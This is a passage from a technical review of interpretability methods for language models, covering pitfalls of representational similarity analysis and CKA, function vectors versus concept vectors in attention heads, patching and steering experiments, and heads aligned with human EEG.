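RSA can also compare two networks by correlating their similarity matrices for the same inputs. Lampinen and colleagues compared networks trained on both the easy and the hard feature with networks trained on only one, using five of each kind. The two-feature networks looked very similar to the easy-only networks and very different from the hard-only networks, although they share one feature with each. The hard-only networks didn't look particularly similar to one another either.

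In a related comparison, networks that computed the same two hard features scored as less similar to each other than to networks that computed only easy ones. The pattern was similar with Euclidean or cosine distances, and with Pearson's or Spearman's correlation, so choosing another common measure would not have prevented the mistake.

A low similarity score is weak evidence that two systems compute different things. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, show this with four model neurons that respond to directions on a circle. The neurons' preferred directions are 90 degrees apart, and rotating all four by an angle φ loses no information, because an adjusted readout still recovers the stimulus perfectly. For four test stimuli 90 degrees apart, the similarity between neighbors is sin φ cos φ. This is 0 without rotation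 and 0.5 at 45 degrees, compared with a similarity of 1 between a stimulus and itself. The rotated and unrotated codes therefore have different similarity matrices, even though they work equally well for any task that treats all directions alike.

### Four prompts and two features

The same bias affects comparisons with a design matrix. In an invented example, a head's output has two coordinates. The first is 3 or −3, depending on a simple feature, and the second is 1 or −1, depending on a complex one. Four prompts cover the combinations (±3, ±1) and make six pairs:

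| Pairs | Number | Cosine | Rank | Simple feature predicts | Complex feature predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same simple, different complex | 2 | 0.8 | 5.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Different simple, same complex | 2 | −0.8 | 3.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Both different | 2 | −1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

With Spearman's correlation, the simple feature scores 12 / √(16 × 12), or about 0.87, and the complex feature scores 0. Yet the sign of each coordinate gives the value of its feature exactly, so a later component could read either one. The complex feature scores 0 because pairs that share it rank above those that share neither feature and below those that share the simple one, and these differences cancel. Pearson's correlation gives 0.99 for the simple feature and −0.41 for the complex one, and a reader could take the negative score to mean that the head separates prompts with the same complex feature.

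A small imbalance is enough to produce these scores. If both coordinates were ±1, each feature would score 0.5. If the first were ±1.1 instead, the cosines would be in the same order as in the table, so the Spearman scores would still be 0.87 and 0.

Fitting both design matrices together recovers the missing complex feature. Each of the six cosines equals −1, plus 1.8 if the pair shares the simple feature, plus 0.2 if it shares the complex one. But this works only if the researcher already suspects the complex feature is present and includes a matrix for it. In real data, noise could also hide a contribution of 0.2.

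The same imbalance may explain why the keys of the abstraction heads in the rule task scored low on the token matrix, even though those heads seem to match tokens.

Interventions don't fully solve this problem. Lampinen and colleagues point out that researchers often choose what to intervene on by looking at representations, so they may never test a feature with low variance. A strong intervention on one feature can also override the effect of another, which may lead the researcher to wrongly conclude that the first feature alone controls the behavior.

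### Features that vary together

RSA can also give a high score for a feature that a system doesn't use, if that feature correlates with one it does use in the chosen stimuli. For example, some prompts might ask for the opposite of a word and others for its plural. Many words with familiar opposites are adjectives, while words with plurals are nouns. A head that encodes only the part of speech could then appear to represent the task, and presenting each task as both a list and a question would not separate the two features.

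Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, created such a confound on purpose. They trained one network to classify ordinary pictures into ten categories, and others on copies in which the position of a single altered pixel indicated the category. The ordinary network ignored the pixel, but the others had learned to rely on it, since they classified marked pictures perfectly and performed near chance on unmarked ones.

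For one of the pixel networks, the researchers put the pixels of two categories close together if the ordinary network represented those categories as similar. On marked pictures, this network's RSA score with the ordinary network was about as high as the score between two ordinary networks. The scores were much lower when the pixel distances were unrelated to the ordinary network's geometry or ran opposite to it. On unmarked pictures, all the pixel networks scored low. The researchers found the same effect with recordings from macaque visual cortex. A network that relied on a small patch matched these recordings as well as a normally trained network did.

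Dujmović and colleagues chose the positions to produce this result, so the experiment shows that the error is possible but not how often it occurs. They argue that the error is plausible in ordinary datasets because natural categories are nested. Dogs and cats resemble each other in shape, color and texture, and differ from airplanes and ships in all three. A system that uses only texture could therefore have much the same geometry as one that uses only shape.

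One remedy is to write a competing design matrix for each rival feature and ask what the hypothesis explains beyond it. Suppose a head correlates at 0.6 with the task matrix and at 0.7 with a part-of-speech matrix, and the two matrices correlate with each other at 0.8. The partial correlation with the task, after accounting for part of speech, is

(0.6 − 0.7 × 0.8) / √((1 − 0.7²)(1 − 0.8²)) ≈ 0.09.

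Almost all of the apparent evidence for the task disappears. However, the calculation can't separate two identical matrices, and it removes only the rival explanations that the researcher has thought of. Dujmović and colleagues warn that regressing out confounds may be insufficient because complex stimuli can contain unknown ones.

It is better to choose stimuli that break the link between part of speech and task. Dujmovic, Bowers and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic*, recommend studies that manipulate images in theoretically motivated ways. For the two word tasks, this would mean using nouns such as "friend", which has both an opposite ("enemy") and a plural ("friends"). Each word can then appear in both tasks, so part of speech no longer predicts the task.

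### A few large dimensions

Cosine similarity adds up a contribution from every dimension of two vectors, so a few dimensions with very large values can dominate the sum. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured these contributions in GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. For random pairs of tokens in the last layer of GPT-2, one of the 768 dimensions supplied 76 percent of the average cosine, and three together supplied 97 percent.

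A large dimension does little harm to RSA if its value is nearly constant, because it raises all the cosines without changing their order much. The problem is a large dimension that also varies. Timkey and van Schijndel tested for this by removing the dominant dimensions and checking how well the new cosines predicted the old ones:

| Model and layer | Dimensions removed | Variance in the original cosines explained (%) |
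|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 1 | 81.9 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 3 | 23.2 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 1 | 4.6 |
| XLNet, layer 12 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Word2vec (one fixed vector per word) | 5 | 98.8 |

In these late layers of BERT and XLNet, a single dimension out of 768 largely determined which tokens looked similar.

The dimensions that dominated the similarity scores mattered much less to the models' predictions. Setting them to zero in the last layer of GPT-2 or XLNet barely changed the predicted probabilities. They often responded to full stops or to the first position in the text, so an RSA score computed from them could reflect punctuation and position more than meaning.

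Standardization, which subtracts each dimension's mean and divides by its standard deviation, reduces the problem by making all dimensions vary equally. Timkey and van Schijndel found that similarity scores from standardized vectors matched human ratings of word similarity better than scores from the original vectors in every model and layer except the early layers of BERT. Subtracting the mean alone was not enough in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant dimensions still varied too much.

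In the (±3, ±1) example, standardization turns both coordinates into ±1 and gives both features a score of 0.5. Standardization works there because each feature has its own dimension. In the networks with an easy and a hard feature, most units responded to the easy one, and even units that carried information about the hard one usually varied more with the easy one. Standardizing each unit can't equalize features that share units in this way.

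Standardizing each dimension can also amplify noise, because it gives a dimension that hardly varies, and that the model may not use, the same weight as all the others. The means and standard deviations need to be estimated from a large and varied sample of text, since estimates from a few dozen prompts would be unreliable. Timkey and van Schijndel studied layer representations in four models, so their results don't show how severe the problem is in the output of a single attention head, which is a different vector.

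### Pairs that share a prompt

Because pairs that share a prompt aren't independent, the ordinary significance test for a correlation can make a chance result look almost certain.

Suppose that half of 40 prompts express one concept and half another, and that a head sorts them into two groups of 20 for reasons unrelated to either concept. By luck, 14 of the 20 prompts for the first concept fall into one group, and 14 of the 20 for the second fall into the other. If the head gives high similarity within groups and low similarity between them, its correlation with the concept matrix is about 0.14. A standard one-sided test on all 780 pairs gives a p-value of about 0.00006. But if the researcher shuffles the concept labels among the prompts, 2.6 percent of shuffles give a correlation at least as high, so the standard test understates the probability of getting such a correlation by chance by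 a factor of more than 400.

Permuting the prompts corrects this because each shuffle moves all of a prompt's pairs together, but it assumes that the prompts are interchangeable. If the 40 prompts are made up of four paraphrases of each of ten questions, paraphrases of the same question will look similar whatever concept they express. Shuffling all 40 labels separately breaks up these sets and makes the real score look more unusual than it is. The researcher should shuffle the labels of whole questions instead. With five questions for each concept, there are only 126 ways to divide them, so the p-value can't fall below about 0.008.

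A permutation test also shows only whether a score is higher than chance, so a part-of-speech head would pass easily in the confounded word tasks. A researcher who tests hundreds of heads has to correct for the number of tests, as Yang and colleagues did for their mediation scores.

The hypothesis that fits better on one set of prompts might not fit better on another. To address this problem in brain data, Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, combine cross-validation with bootstrapping, which repeatedly redraws the data to see how much the result varies. They redraw both the subjects and the experimental conditions, so the conclusion can extend to new people and new stimuli. They checked the method on simulated data for which they knew the correct model. In a study of attention heads, prompts take the place of conditions, but redrawing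 them can't compensate for a narrow selection because every new sample comes from the same set.

### Bias from small samples

Some similarity measures are too high on average when the sample is small. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) shows this for centered kernel alignment (CKA), a relative of RSA that also compares two similarity matrices. At some ratios of samples to dimensions, standard CKA reached its maximum on independent random data. On brain recordings, shuffling which response belonged to which stimulus hardly changed the score.

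Standard CKA can give unrelated representations a high score because it includes each prompt's similarity to itself. Random vectors with many dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another, so in both similarity matrices each prompt resembles itself and almost nothing else. For two independent sets of normally distributed random vectors, linear CKA is roughly p / (p + n), where n is the number of prompts and p the number of dimensions. With 40 prompts, the score is 0.76 for 128 dimensions and 0.99 for 4,096. With 1,000 prompts and 128 dimensions, it falls to 0.11. A debiased version of CKA corrects this. The RSA procedure used for attention heads avoids this particular bias by leaving out comparisons of a prompt with itself.

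RSA has a similar problem when it compares averages. Suppose a researcher represents each concept by a head's average output over m wordings, and the outputs for each concept vary around their true average with total variance s². The expected squared distance between two concepts is then the true squared distance plus 2s²/m. If s² is 10 and each concept has five wordings, two concepts that the head doesn't distinguish will appear to have a squared distance of 4 on average. With 20 wordings, the figure is 1. When concepts have different numbers of wordings, those with fewer will seem farther from all the others, which can change the order of the distances and therefore the RSA score.

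Cross-validated distances remove this bias. The researcher divides the wordings into two halves, computes the difference between the two concepts' average outputs in each half, and takes the dot product of the two differences. Chance differences in one half are unrelated to those in the other, so they cancel on average, and the expected result for two identical concepts is zero. Individual estimates vary more than ordinary distances and can be negative, which makes them hard to use with few wordings. The halves must also be independent. An unusual word that appears in both still affects the result, as does any confound that accompanies the concept in every wording.

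## Function vectors and concept vectors: causal effect against invariance

A language model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. Given "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", it answers "dirty", although the prompt never mentions opposites. Some attention heads have to pass on what the examples have in common, and researchers can search for them with mediation or RSA. On the same prompts, the two methods find almost entirely different heads.

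### Building a function vector

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) used causal mediation to select attention heads. They ranked heads by the average indirect effect (AIE) described earlier for the rule task, which measures how much inserting a head's average output from intact prompts raises the probability of the correct answer on prompts with shuffled answers. They then summed the top heads' average outputs for a task to get that task's function vector.

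In symbols:

AIE(h) = mean over t and p of [P(y | p, h ← ā(h, t)) − P(y | p)]

v(t) = Σ ā(h, t), summed over the selected heads

Here t is a task, p a shuffled prompt for it, y the correct answer, and ā(h, t) the average output of head h on intact prompts. All tasks use the same heads, so the vectors for opposites and plurals differ only in those heads' outputs. Todd and colleagues selected 10 of GPT-J's 448 heads and 100 of the 5,120 in Llama 2 70B. The 10 in GPT-J attend mainly to the answers in the examples.

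To test a vector, they added it to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers. These are average accuracies over six tasks, including opposites, plurals and translation into French:

| Model | Shuffled examples (%) | With vector (%) | No examples (%) | With vector (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1 | 90.8 | 5.5 | 57.5 |
| GPT-NeoX | 32.5 | 90.7 | 6.7 | 57.1 |
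| Llama 2 70B | 52.3 | 96.5 | 8.2 | 83.8 |

The percentages cover only questions that the model answers correctly with ten intact examples, so they measure how much of that ability the vector restores. When the average of the whole residual stream was added instead, GPT-J answered only 9.5 percent correctly without examples, so selecting heads makes a large difference. Vectors added in late layers had little effect, which suggests that a function vector triggers later processing instead of supplying the answer.

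Across 20 other prompt layouts, with different prefixes and separators, the vectors also raised GPT-J's accuracy without examples from 6.2 to 40.0 percent. For the prompt "The word 'x', means", the vector for opposites increased how often GPT-J produced the opposite of x from 1.5 to 55.2 percent.

Because of this portability, researchers often treat a function vector as a representation of the concept itself. But these tests vary only the prompt that receives the vector, so they don't show whether the model would produce the same vector if the task were presented differently.

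### Seven concepts in three formats

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, varied the prompts that the vectors come from. They used seven concepts: antonym, synonym, category, cause and effect, translation, past tense and plural. Each concept appeared in open-ended English questions, open-ended French or Spanish questions, and multiple-choice English questions. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and Qwen2.5 7B and 72B 50 prompts for each of the 21 combinations of concept and format, or 1,050 prompts in total.

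They computed the AIE with the same formula but averaged it over all 21 combinations, whereas Todd and colleagues used only open-ended English prompts. Any preference for one format in the resulting heads is therefore not simply a result of searching only that format.

The other search applied RSA to every head, using two design matrices. The concept matrix predicts high similarity for pairs of prompts that share a concept, whatever their format. The format matrix predicts high similarity for pairs that share a question type (open-ended or multiple-choice), whatever their language. A concept vector sums the outputs of the heads with the highest concept scores.

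The 1,050 prompts make 550,725 pairs. About 14 percent of the pairs share a concept, and in two thirds of those the two prompts have different formats, so a head can't score well if it represents the concept consistently only within each format. Because of ties in the design matrix, even a head that ranked every same-concept pair above every other pair would score about 0.60, so 0.5 is a high score in this study.

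### How far the two sets overlap

Opiełka and colleagues counted how many heads appear near the top of both rankings. The last column adds the number that two random selections of 100 heads would share on average:

| Model | Heads in model | Shared in top 5 | Shared in top 20 | Shared in top 100 | Expected in top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 0 | 1 | 28 | 9.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5,120 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2.0 |
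| Qwen2.5 7B | 784 | 0 | 4 | 39 | 12.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 5,120 | 0 | 1 | 13 | 2.0 |

The two sets used to build the vectors, with at most five heads each in most of the analyses, therefore share no heads in any model. This rules out the hypothesis that the heads with the most invariant representations also have the largest individual effects. It doesn't show that invariance and causal effect exclude each other, since two random sets of five would rarely share a head either. Further down the rankings, the overlap is three to seven times what would be expected by chance, so a head that ranks high on one measure is more likely than others to rank high on the other.

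The two kinds of head occur at similar depths. Averaged over the heads in each layer, both scores rise and fall in roughly the same layers, so comparing only layers could hide the fact that the methods pick out different heads. Very few heads have a high AIE, and most score close to zero.

### Clusters by format and by concept

In Llama 3.1 70B, concept vectors cluster by concept across formats, while function vectors cluster by question type. The average cosine similarity between vectors from the same question type was 0.90 for function vectors and 0.55 for concept vectors, so concept vectors also retain some information about format. Function vectors for the same concept were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice questions.

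Function vectors for multiple-choice prompts may form a separate cluster because these prompts require a letter, while open-ended prompts require a word. To test this, Opiełka and colleagues wrote multiple-choice prompts that the model had to answer with one of the listed words. The function vectors still formed a separate multiple-choice cluster.

Another possibility is that the selection mixes heads for the task with heads for handling answer options. The researchers therefore isolated three heads that ranked in the top ten for each of the three formats separately. The outputs of these heads clustered by concept within multiple-choice prompts, but outputs for the same concept were again nearly at right angles between multiple-choice and open-ended prompts. They conclude that function vectors encode something like "antonym in multiple-choice format", and that no format-independent version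 of the concept is linearly accessible in them.

The last part of this conclusion is too strong. Suppose a head's output for a concept in each of two formats is the sum of a shared part of length 1 and a format-specific part of length 5, and all three parts are orthogonal. The cosine between the two outputs is 1/(1 + 25), or about 0.04, yet a later component that reads only the shared direction receives the same signal from both. A small component can also have a large effect on the output, as the networks with known features showed. Near-zero cosines therefore show that format dominates the function vectors, but they don't rule out a common direction for the concept.

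Concept vectors have limits too. In *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the work, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025) also looked for heads that represent "previous" and "next" the same way in lists of weekdays or letters as in rows of arbitrary symbols. No head scored above 0.16, compared with a maximum of 0.75 for verbal concepts. Yet Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 98 percent of the list questions and 62 percent of the symbol questions. The model can therefore do these tasks without a shared representation that RSA can detect, though the researchers note that one might still exist but be nonlinear or hidden by simpler features.

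### Patching from one format into another

Ordinary patching takes a head's average output from one format and inserts it into a corrupted prompt in the same format. This might favor heads that are specific to a format. As a control, Opiełka and colleagues took the average from one format and inserted it into another, in all six combinations, using Llama 3.1 70B:

| Source → target | Highest AIE of any head | Shared with top 5 function-vector heads | Shared with top 5 concept-vector heads |
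|---|---|---|---|
| English → French | 0.22 | 4 | 0 |
| French → English | 0.41 | 4 | 0 |
| Multiple-choice → English | 0.23 | 3 | 0 |
| Multiple-choice → French | 0.12 | 4 | 0 |
| English → multiple-choice | 0.02 | 2 | 0 |
| French → multiple-choice | 0.01 | 1 | 0 |

"English" and "French" mean open-ended questions in those languages. The control mostly identified the original function-vector heads and never a top concept-vector head, so patching within a format doesn't explain the separation. The evidence is weakest for patches into multiple-choice prompts, where no head recovered more than 2 percentage points of probability, which left little basis for ranking the heads.

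The control also bears on the finding that outputs for different formats are orthogonal. Patching in the head's average output over multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of the correct open-ended English answer by 23 points. This suggests that the outputs for the two formats share something later layers can use, but part of the rise could come from removing the misleading signal that the head produced on the corrupted prompt. Patching in the multiple-choice average for a different concept would separate these explanations, since it removes the misleading signal but supplies the wrong concept.

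### Steering with "salty"

To test whether concept vectors can influence an answer at all, Opiełka and colleagues used ambiguous prompts with three examples of one concept and two of translation from English into French. Without intervention, models usually continue with the translation. The researchers added a vector v for the other concept to the residual stream h at the last token:

h ← h + αv

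They tried values of the multiplier α between 1 and 15 and used antonym prompts to choose the best α and number of heads for each model. The best α was 10 in three models and 15 in Qwen2.5 72B.

One prompt asks about the word "salty". Llama 3.1 70B gives the beginning of a French translation a probability of 49 percent and the antonym "sweet" only 2 percent. The researchers then added the antonym vector, taken from each of the three formats in turn. These are the tokens whose probability rose most, in percentage points:

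| Vector taken from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English open-ended | "sweet" +56, "fresh" +16 | "sweet" +49, "fresh" +8 |
| French open-ended | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54, "fresh" +9 |
| Multiple-choice | opening bracket +53, "A" +1 | "sweet" +35, "fresh" +12 |

"Su" and "dou" are the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", two French words for "sweet". The French function vector therefore carries the concept of an antonym, but also an instruction to answer in a foreign language. The multiple-choice function vector mainly promotes the bracket that precedes an answer letter. The concept vector promotes "sweet" in all three cases, though less strongly when it comes from multiple-choice prompts.

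Across the other concepts and models, function vectors usually had the larger effect when they came from English open-ended prompts, like those in the test, and concept vectors were more consistent across formats. But in the 2025 version, both kinds of vector lost almost all their effect when they came from multiple-choice prompts. So how well a concept vector transfers depends on the details of the experiment.

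Function vectors from Spanish prompts pushed the larger models toward French translations almost as strongly as vectors from French prompts did, so the foreign-language signal isn't specific to French. Opiełka and colleagues also wrote the ambiguous prompts in Spanish, with Spanish-to-English translation as the competing task. Concept vectors from English prompts promoted Spanish antonyms, such as "muerto" ("dead") after "vivo" ("alive"). The concept vector seems to strengthen the antonym concept, and the prompt determines the output language.

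But concept vectors need a prompt that already contains the concept, and they had almost no effect on prompts without examples. On such prompts in the 2025 experiments, function vectors produced the right answer 58 percent of the time in Llama 3.1 70B, and concept vectors 2 percent. That comparison was uneven because the function vectors used 100 heads and the concept vectors three, but the 2026 study used equal numbers and also found that concept vectors had a minimal effect.

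### Mediating, steering and encoding

Descriptions of these results can easily run together three claims that need different evidence:

| Claim | Suitable test | Function-vector heads | Concept-vector heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| The head mediates the behavior in normal operation | Patch or remove outputs at their natural size | Supported | No sizable effect found when patched one at a time |
| Its output can change the behavior when injected and scaled | Steering | Supported, even without examples | Supported when the prompt contains the concept |
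| It encodes the concept invariantly | Compare outputs across changes of format | Only within a question type | Largely supported for the three formats |

The strongest evidence that function-vector heads mediate ordinary in-context learning comes from removing them. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) removed these heads from 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters by replacing the heads' outputs with averages. They tested the models on 19 tasks that they had not used to select the heads, with ten intact examples in each prompt. Accuracy fell much further than when they removed the same number of random heads, especially in the larger models.

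Yin and Steinhardt also found that removal experiments can easily mislead researchers about which heads matter. Removing induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, also lowered accuracy. But function-vector heads tend to have high induction scores, so removing many induction heads also removes some function-vector heads. When Yin and Steinhardt kept the top 2 percent of function-vector heads in place, removing induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads in models with more than a billion parameters.

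Steering tests whether a head can influence the model's answers. The multiplier of 10 or 15 adds a much larger signal than the heads normally produce, so the "salty" result doesn't show that concept-vector heads influence answers without intervention. The same applies to the function vectors in that experiment, which is why the removal results matter. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) uses injection to test whether a function vector from a single prompt is "sufficient" to restore the task in a prompt without examples. As in the rule task, "sufficient" assumes that the rest of the network is intact.

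Steering a model with a vector doesn't show what information can be read from the vector, either. *Steerable but Not Decodable* reports that, across 12 tasks and six models, function vectors routinely steered the model even when converting intermediate activations into logits did not reveal the correct answer at any layer. This is consistent with the vector triggering a computation in later layers.

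Similarity across formats is evidence that heads encode a concept, but it doesn't show that the model uses it. In 2025, Opiełka and colleagues found that concept vectors can represent the right concept even when the model answers wrongly. They infer that the heads detect concepts independently of the output. The model may instead use the correct concept and make its mistake afterward, for example by choosing the wrong antonym. In that case, a head could contribute to every answer and still look the same on correct and incorrect ones.

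### Why a low average indirect effect is ambiguous

Opiełka and colleagues conclude from the patching results that concept-vector heads don't appear to drive behavior in these tasks. But the AIE measures the effect of restoring one head when the model runs on a corrupted prompt. As in the name circuit, a head can have an AIE near zero and still matter on an intact prompt if it depends on other heads that the corruption has disrupted.

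Suppose the function-vector heads start the task and the concept-vector heads only strengthen it. Invented probabilities for the correct answer could then look like this:

| | Function-vector heads corrupted | Function-vector heads clean |
|---|---|---|
| Concept-vector heads corrupted | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Concept-vector heads clean | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Restoring the concept-vector heads on the corrupted prompt has no effect, while corrupting them on the clean prompt lowers the probability by 0.3. The interaction is 0.8 − 0.5 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.3. The steering results fit this pattern, because concept vectors worked only when the concept was already in the prompt. These results don't prove the interaction, since the vectors were far larger than their natural size.

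The researchers suggest that concept-vector heads may detect the concept and pass it to function-vector heads, which carry out the task, or that they may form a backup circuit. If they did pass the concept on, restoring one concept-vector head should have some effect through the function-vector heads, unless those heads need the same signal from several concept-vector heads. The two sets are also at similar depths, which leaves limited room for a strict sequence but doesn't rule one out.

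The backup hypothesis also needs an extra assumption, because if either set of heads were always enough alone, restoring the concept-vector heads should bring back the answer. Restoring just one of them might not, if the signal is spread over several. Backup heads may also become active only when the main heads are missing, as some did in the name circuit. Their average output on intact prompts would then contain little of the backup signal, so patching it in would do nothing. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) raises a related possibility, that an MLP normally relies on two attention heads but works reasonably well with one.

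A model may also use different heads for the same task, depending on the prompt. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) reports that function vectors from written instructions and from examples mostly involve different heads, and that using both vectors together helps. All the formats in the 2026 study present examples, so heads that matter only for instructions would have a low AIE there.

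The output measure also makes the results uncertain. As in factual recall, an effect measured in probability can look tiny when the correct answer starts out very unlikely. Measuring logit differences would show whether the many heads with measured effects near zero contribute so little.

Patching all the concept-vector heads together would test whether their signal is distributed across them. Removing them from intact prompts, both alone and along with the function-vector heads, would test whether the two sets interact and whether one compensates for the loss of the other. The work on brain-aligned heads includes a removal test of both sets, but on a different kind of task, pattern completion.

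### New words and new formats

In the rule task, Yang and colleagues found that symbolic induction heads are largely the same as function-vector heads, and that their outputs reflect an item's role much more than the particular token. This is compatible with the finding that function vectors depend on format, because a representation can be invariant to tokens without being invariant to format.

Opiełka and colleagues (2025) define a representation f as invariant if f(t(x)) = f(x) for every prompt x that expresses the concept and every change t in a chosen set. A representation can therefore be invariant to one set of changes but not to another. Yang and colleagues changed the tokens and kept the layout of the examples, while the later study changed the language and the question type.

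A head that writes "antonym in multiple-choice format" regardless of the words in the prompt would generalize to new words but not to a new format. The function-vector heads behave much like this. Even within multiple-choice prompts, which contained many different words, the three heads common to all formats clustered by concept. Both studies thus find that heads with large causal effects generalize across words within a format.

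The two papers disagree more about what to call symbolic. Opiełka and colleagues argue that concept vectors have the two properties Yang and colleagues require of symbols, invariance and pointers to content stored elsewhere, whereas function vectors store content directly. They cite the finding that function vectors promote brackets and French word fragments. But a signal about the form of an answer need not identify the answer, and the symbolic induction heads carried very little information about which token the model would predict. The bracket result is good evidence against format invariance but weaker evidence about whether the heads use pointers.

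The two studies may also have examined partly different heads, because Yang and colleagues calculated the AIE on the rule task. Testing their heads on the same rules in multiple-choice format would show directly whether the role representation persists when the format changes.

### A part of the activation that is stable and causal

Comparing whole heads does not settle whether part of a head's output could be both invariant and causal. In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) approached this question through the residual stream. In their main task, a reverse dictionary, the model reads example pairs of descriptions and words, then a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and has to answer "moon". Llama 3.1 70B answered 75 percent correctly with one example and 88 percent with 24.

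The researchers recorded the residual stream at the last token for many answer words and looked for a subspace in which the words have the same arrangement across the middle and late layers. They then used RSA to compare this arrangement between different sets of examples and found that it became more consistent as the number of examples grew to 24.

To test whether the model uses the subspace, they split the activation into the part inside it and the part outside it. On corrupted prompts, they replaced only the inside part:

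h(patched) = h(corrupted) + P[h(clean) − h(corrupted)]

P keeps the part of a vector that lies in the subspace. At the best layers, this recovered 91 percent of the log-probability lost when descriptions in the examples were corrupted, 88 percent when answer words were corrupted, and 98 percent when the question was corrupted. Random subspaces with the same number of dimensions recovered much less. But the search favors directions along which activations vary strongly, so the chosen subspace captures more of the activity than a random one. Comparing it with subspaces that have the same share of the variance would be a stricter test.

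Removing the subspace at one layer lowered the log-probability of the correct word by more than 1 in the worst cases, which cut the word's probability to less than 37 percent of its former value. The model still often predicted the word, so other directions carry some of the same information. Keeping only the subspace preserved nearly normal performance except in the final layers.

The most relevant experiment transferred the arrangement from one set of examples to another. Xu and colleagues took the difference between the activations for two words in one context, rotated it to fit the other context using a rotation learned from other words, and added it to the first word's activation there. The model's preference shifted strongly toward the second word, almost as much as when the difference came from the same context. The same structure was therefore stable across contexts and able to control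 the answer, though they had not trained it to have that effect.

Because a rotation was needed, the relations between words stayed the same, but the vectors themselves could change. This is weaker than the invariance Opiełka and colleagues looked for. The contexts also differed only in their examples, which shared one format, and not in language or question type. The concepts were answer words such as "moon" rather than relations such as "antonym".

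The experiment also did not isolate part of a single head's output. But Xu and colleagues found that, in early to middle layers, heads with significant mediation effects wrote more strongly into the subspace than other heads, and in directions closer to the representation already there. To find out whether function-vector heads contain an invariant signal that the model uses, researchers would have to isolate the part of each head's output that stays the same across formats, then patch that part and the remainder separately.

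## Brain-aligned heads: resemblance to human EEG against effect on the answer

Researchers also use RSA for its original purpose, comparing models with brain activity, and often take a close match as a sign that the model and the brain compute something similar. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) tested that inference in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* by removing the heads whose outputs best matched human EEG on a reasoning task. This lowered the model's accuracy on the same task much less than removing heads chosen by mediation.

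### The pattern task and the EEG matrix

Each problem is a sequence of eight items with the last one missing, and follows one of eight patterns. For example, AAABAAA continues with B, and ABABCDC with D. The human data come from *Large Language Models Show Signs of Alignment with Human Neurocognition* (Pinier, Acuña Vargas and colleagues, 2025), in which 25 adults saw sequences of icons and chose the missing icon from four options. They chose correctly 82 percent of the time.

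For the models, words or symbols replace the icons, and three solved examples of the same pattern precede the question. Llama-3.1 70B answered 70.5 percent of the English multiple-choice prompts correctly.

The researchers tracked participants' eye movements and recorded EEG, the electrical activity at the scalp. From 17 electrodes at the front of the head, they took the 600 milliseconds of signal that followed each time a participant's gaze settled on an item in the sequence. They averaged these segments over trials and participants to get one waveform for each pattern. The dissimilarity between two patterns is 1 minus the correlation between their waveforms, and the values for all pairs form an 8 × 8 matrix.

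This matrix has only 28 distinct pairs, which limits its precision. Even if the pairs were independent, which they are not, a correlation would have to reach about 0.37 to be significant at the 5 percent level (two-sided). In the 2025 study, the best layers of eight language models had correlations of 0.17 to 0.25 with the EEG matrix, none of them significant. These correlations were significantly higher than those with EEG recorded just before the response or between trials. That comparison treats the eight models as separate evidence, but any noise in the human data affects all eight alike.

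Selecting the best of thousands of heads makes chance matches likely. Even if none of the 5,120 heads in Llama-3.1 70B were related to the EEG matrix, roughly 20 would have correlations with it above 0.5, again assuming the 28 pairs are independent.

### Three scores for each head

Pinier and colleagues gave every head a brain score, a concept score and a patching score. For the brain score, they averaged the head's output at the last token for each of the eight patterns, computed the dissimilarity between each pair of averages, and correlated the results with the 28 corresponding human EEG values.

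The concept score is the same score used to find concept vectors, with the eight patterns as the concepts. It is computed over 1,200 prompts that use English words, German words or symbols, in open-ended or multiple-choice format.

The concept score compares prompts that share a pattern with prompts that don't, while the brain score depends only on which pairs of different patterns the head represents as more alike. A head that separated all eight patterns perfectly and equally would have an excellent concept score, but its brain score would be undefined because all 28 dissimilarities between patterns would be the same. A weak correlation between the two scores is therefore not surprising.

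The patching score is the average indirect effect used to find function-vector heads. In the corrupted prompts, the first part of every sequence is scrambled and the solved examples have random answers.

Todd and colleagues averaged each head's outputs on intact prompts separately for each task. Here the average covers all eight patterns, so it carries little information about which pattern a particular prompt follows. A head that passes on this information could have a low patching score even if the model relies on that head.

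### Attribution patching

Exact patching needs a separate run for every head on every prompt, or about a million runs for Llama-3.1 70B on 200 prompts. To avoid this many runs in the other 16 models, Pinier and colleagues used attribution patching, the gradient-based approximation mentioned earlier for arithmetic circuits. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda presents it as a fast way to find components worth testing exactly.

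The estimated average indirect effect of head h is

AIE(h) ≈ mean over p of ∇P(y | p) · [ā(h) − a(h, p)]

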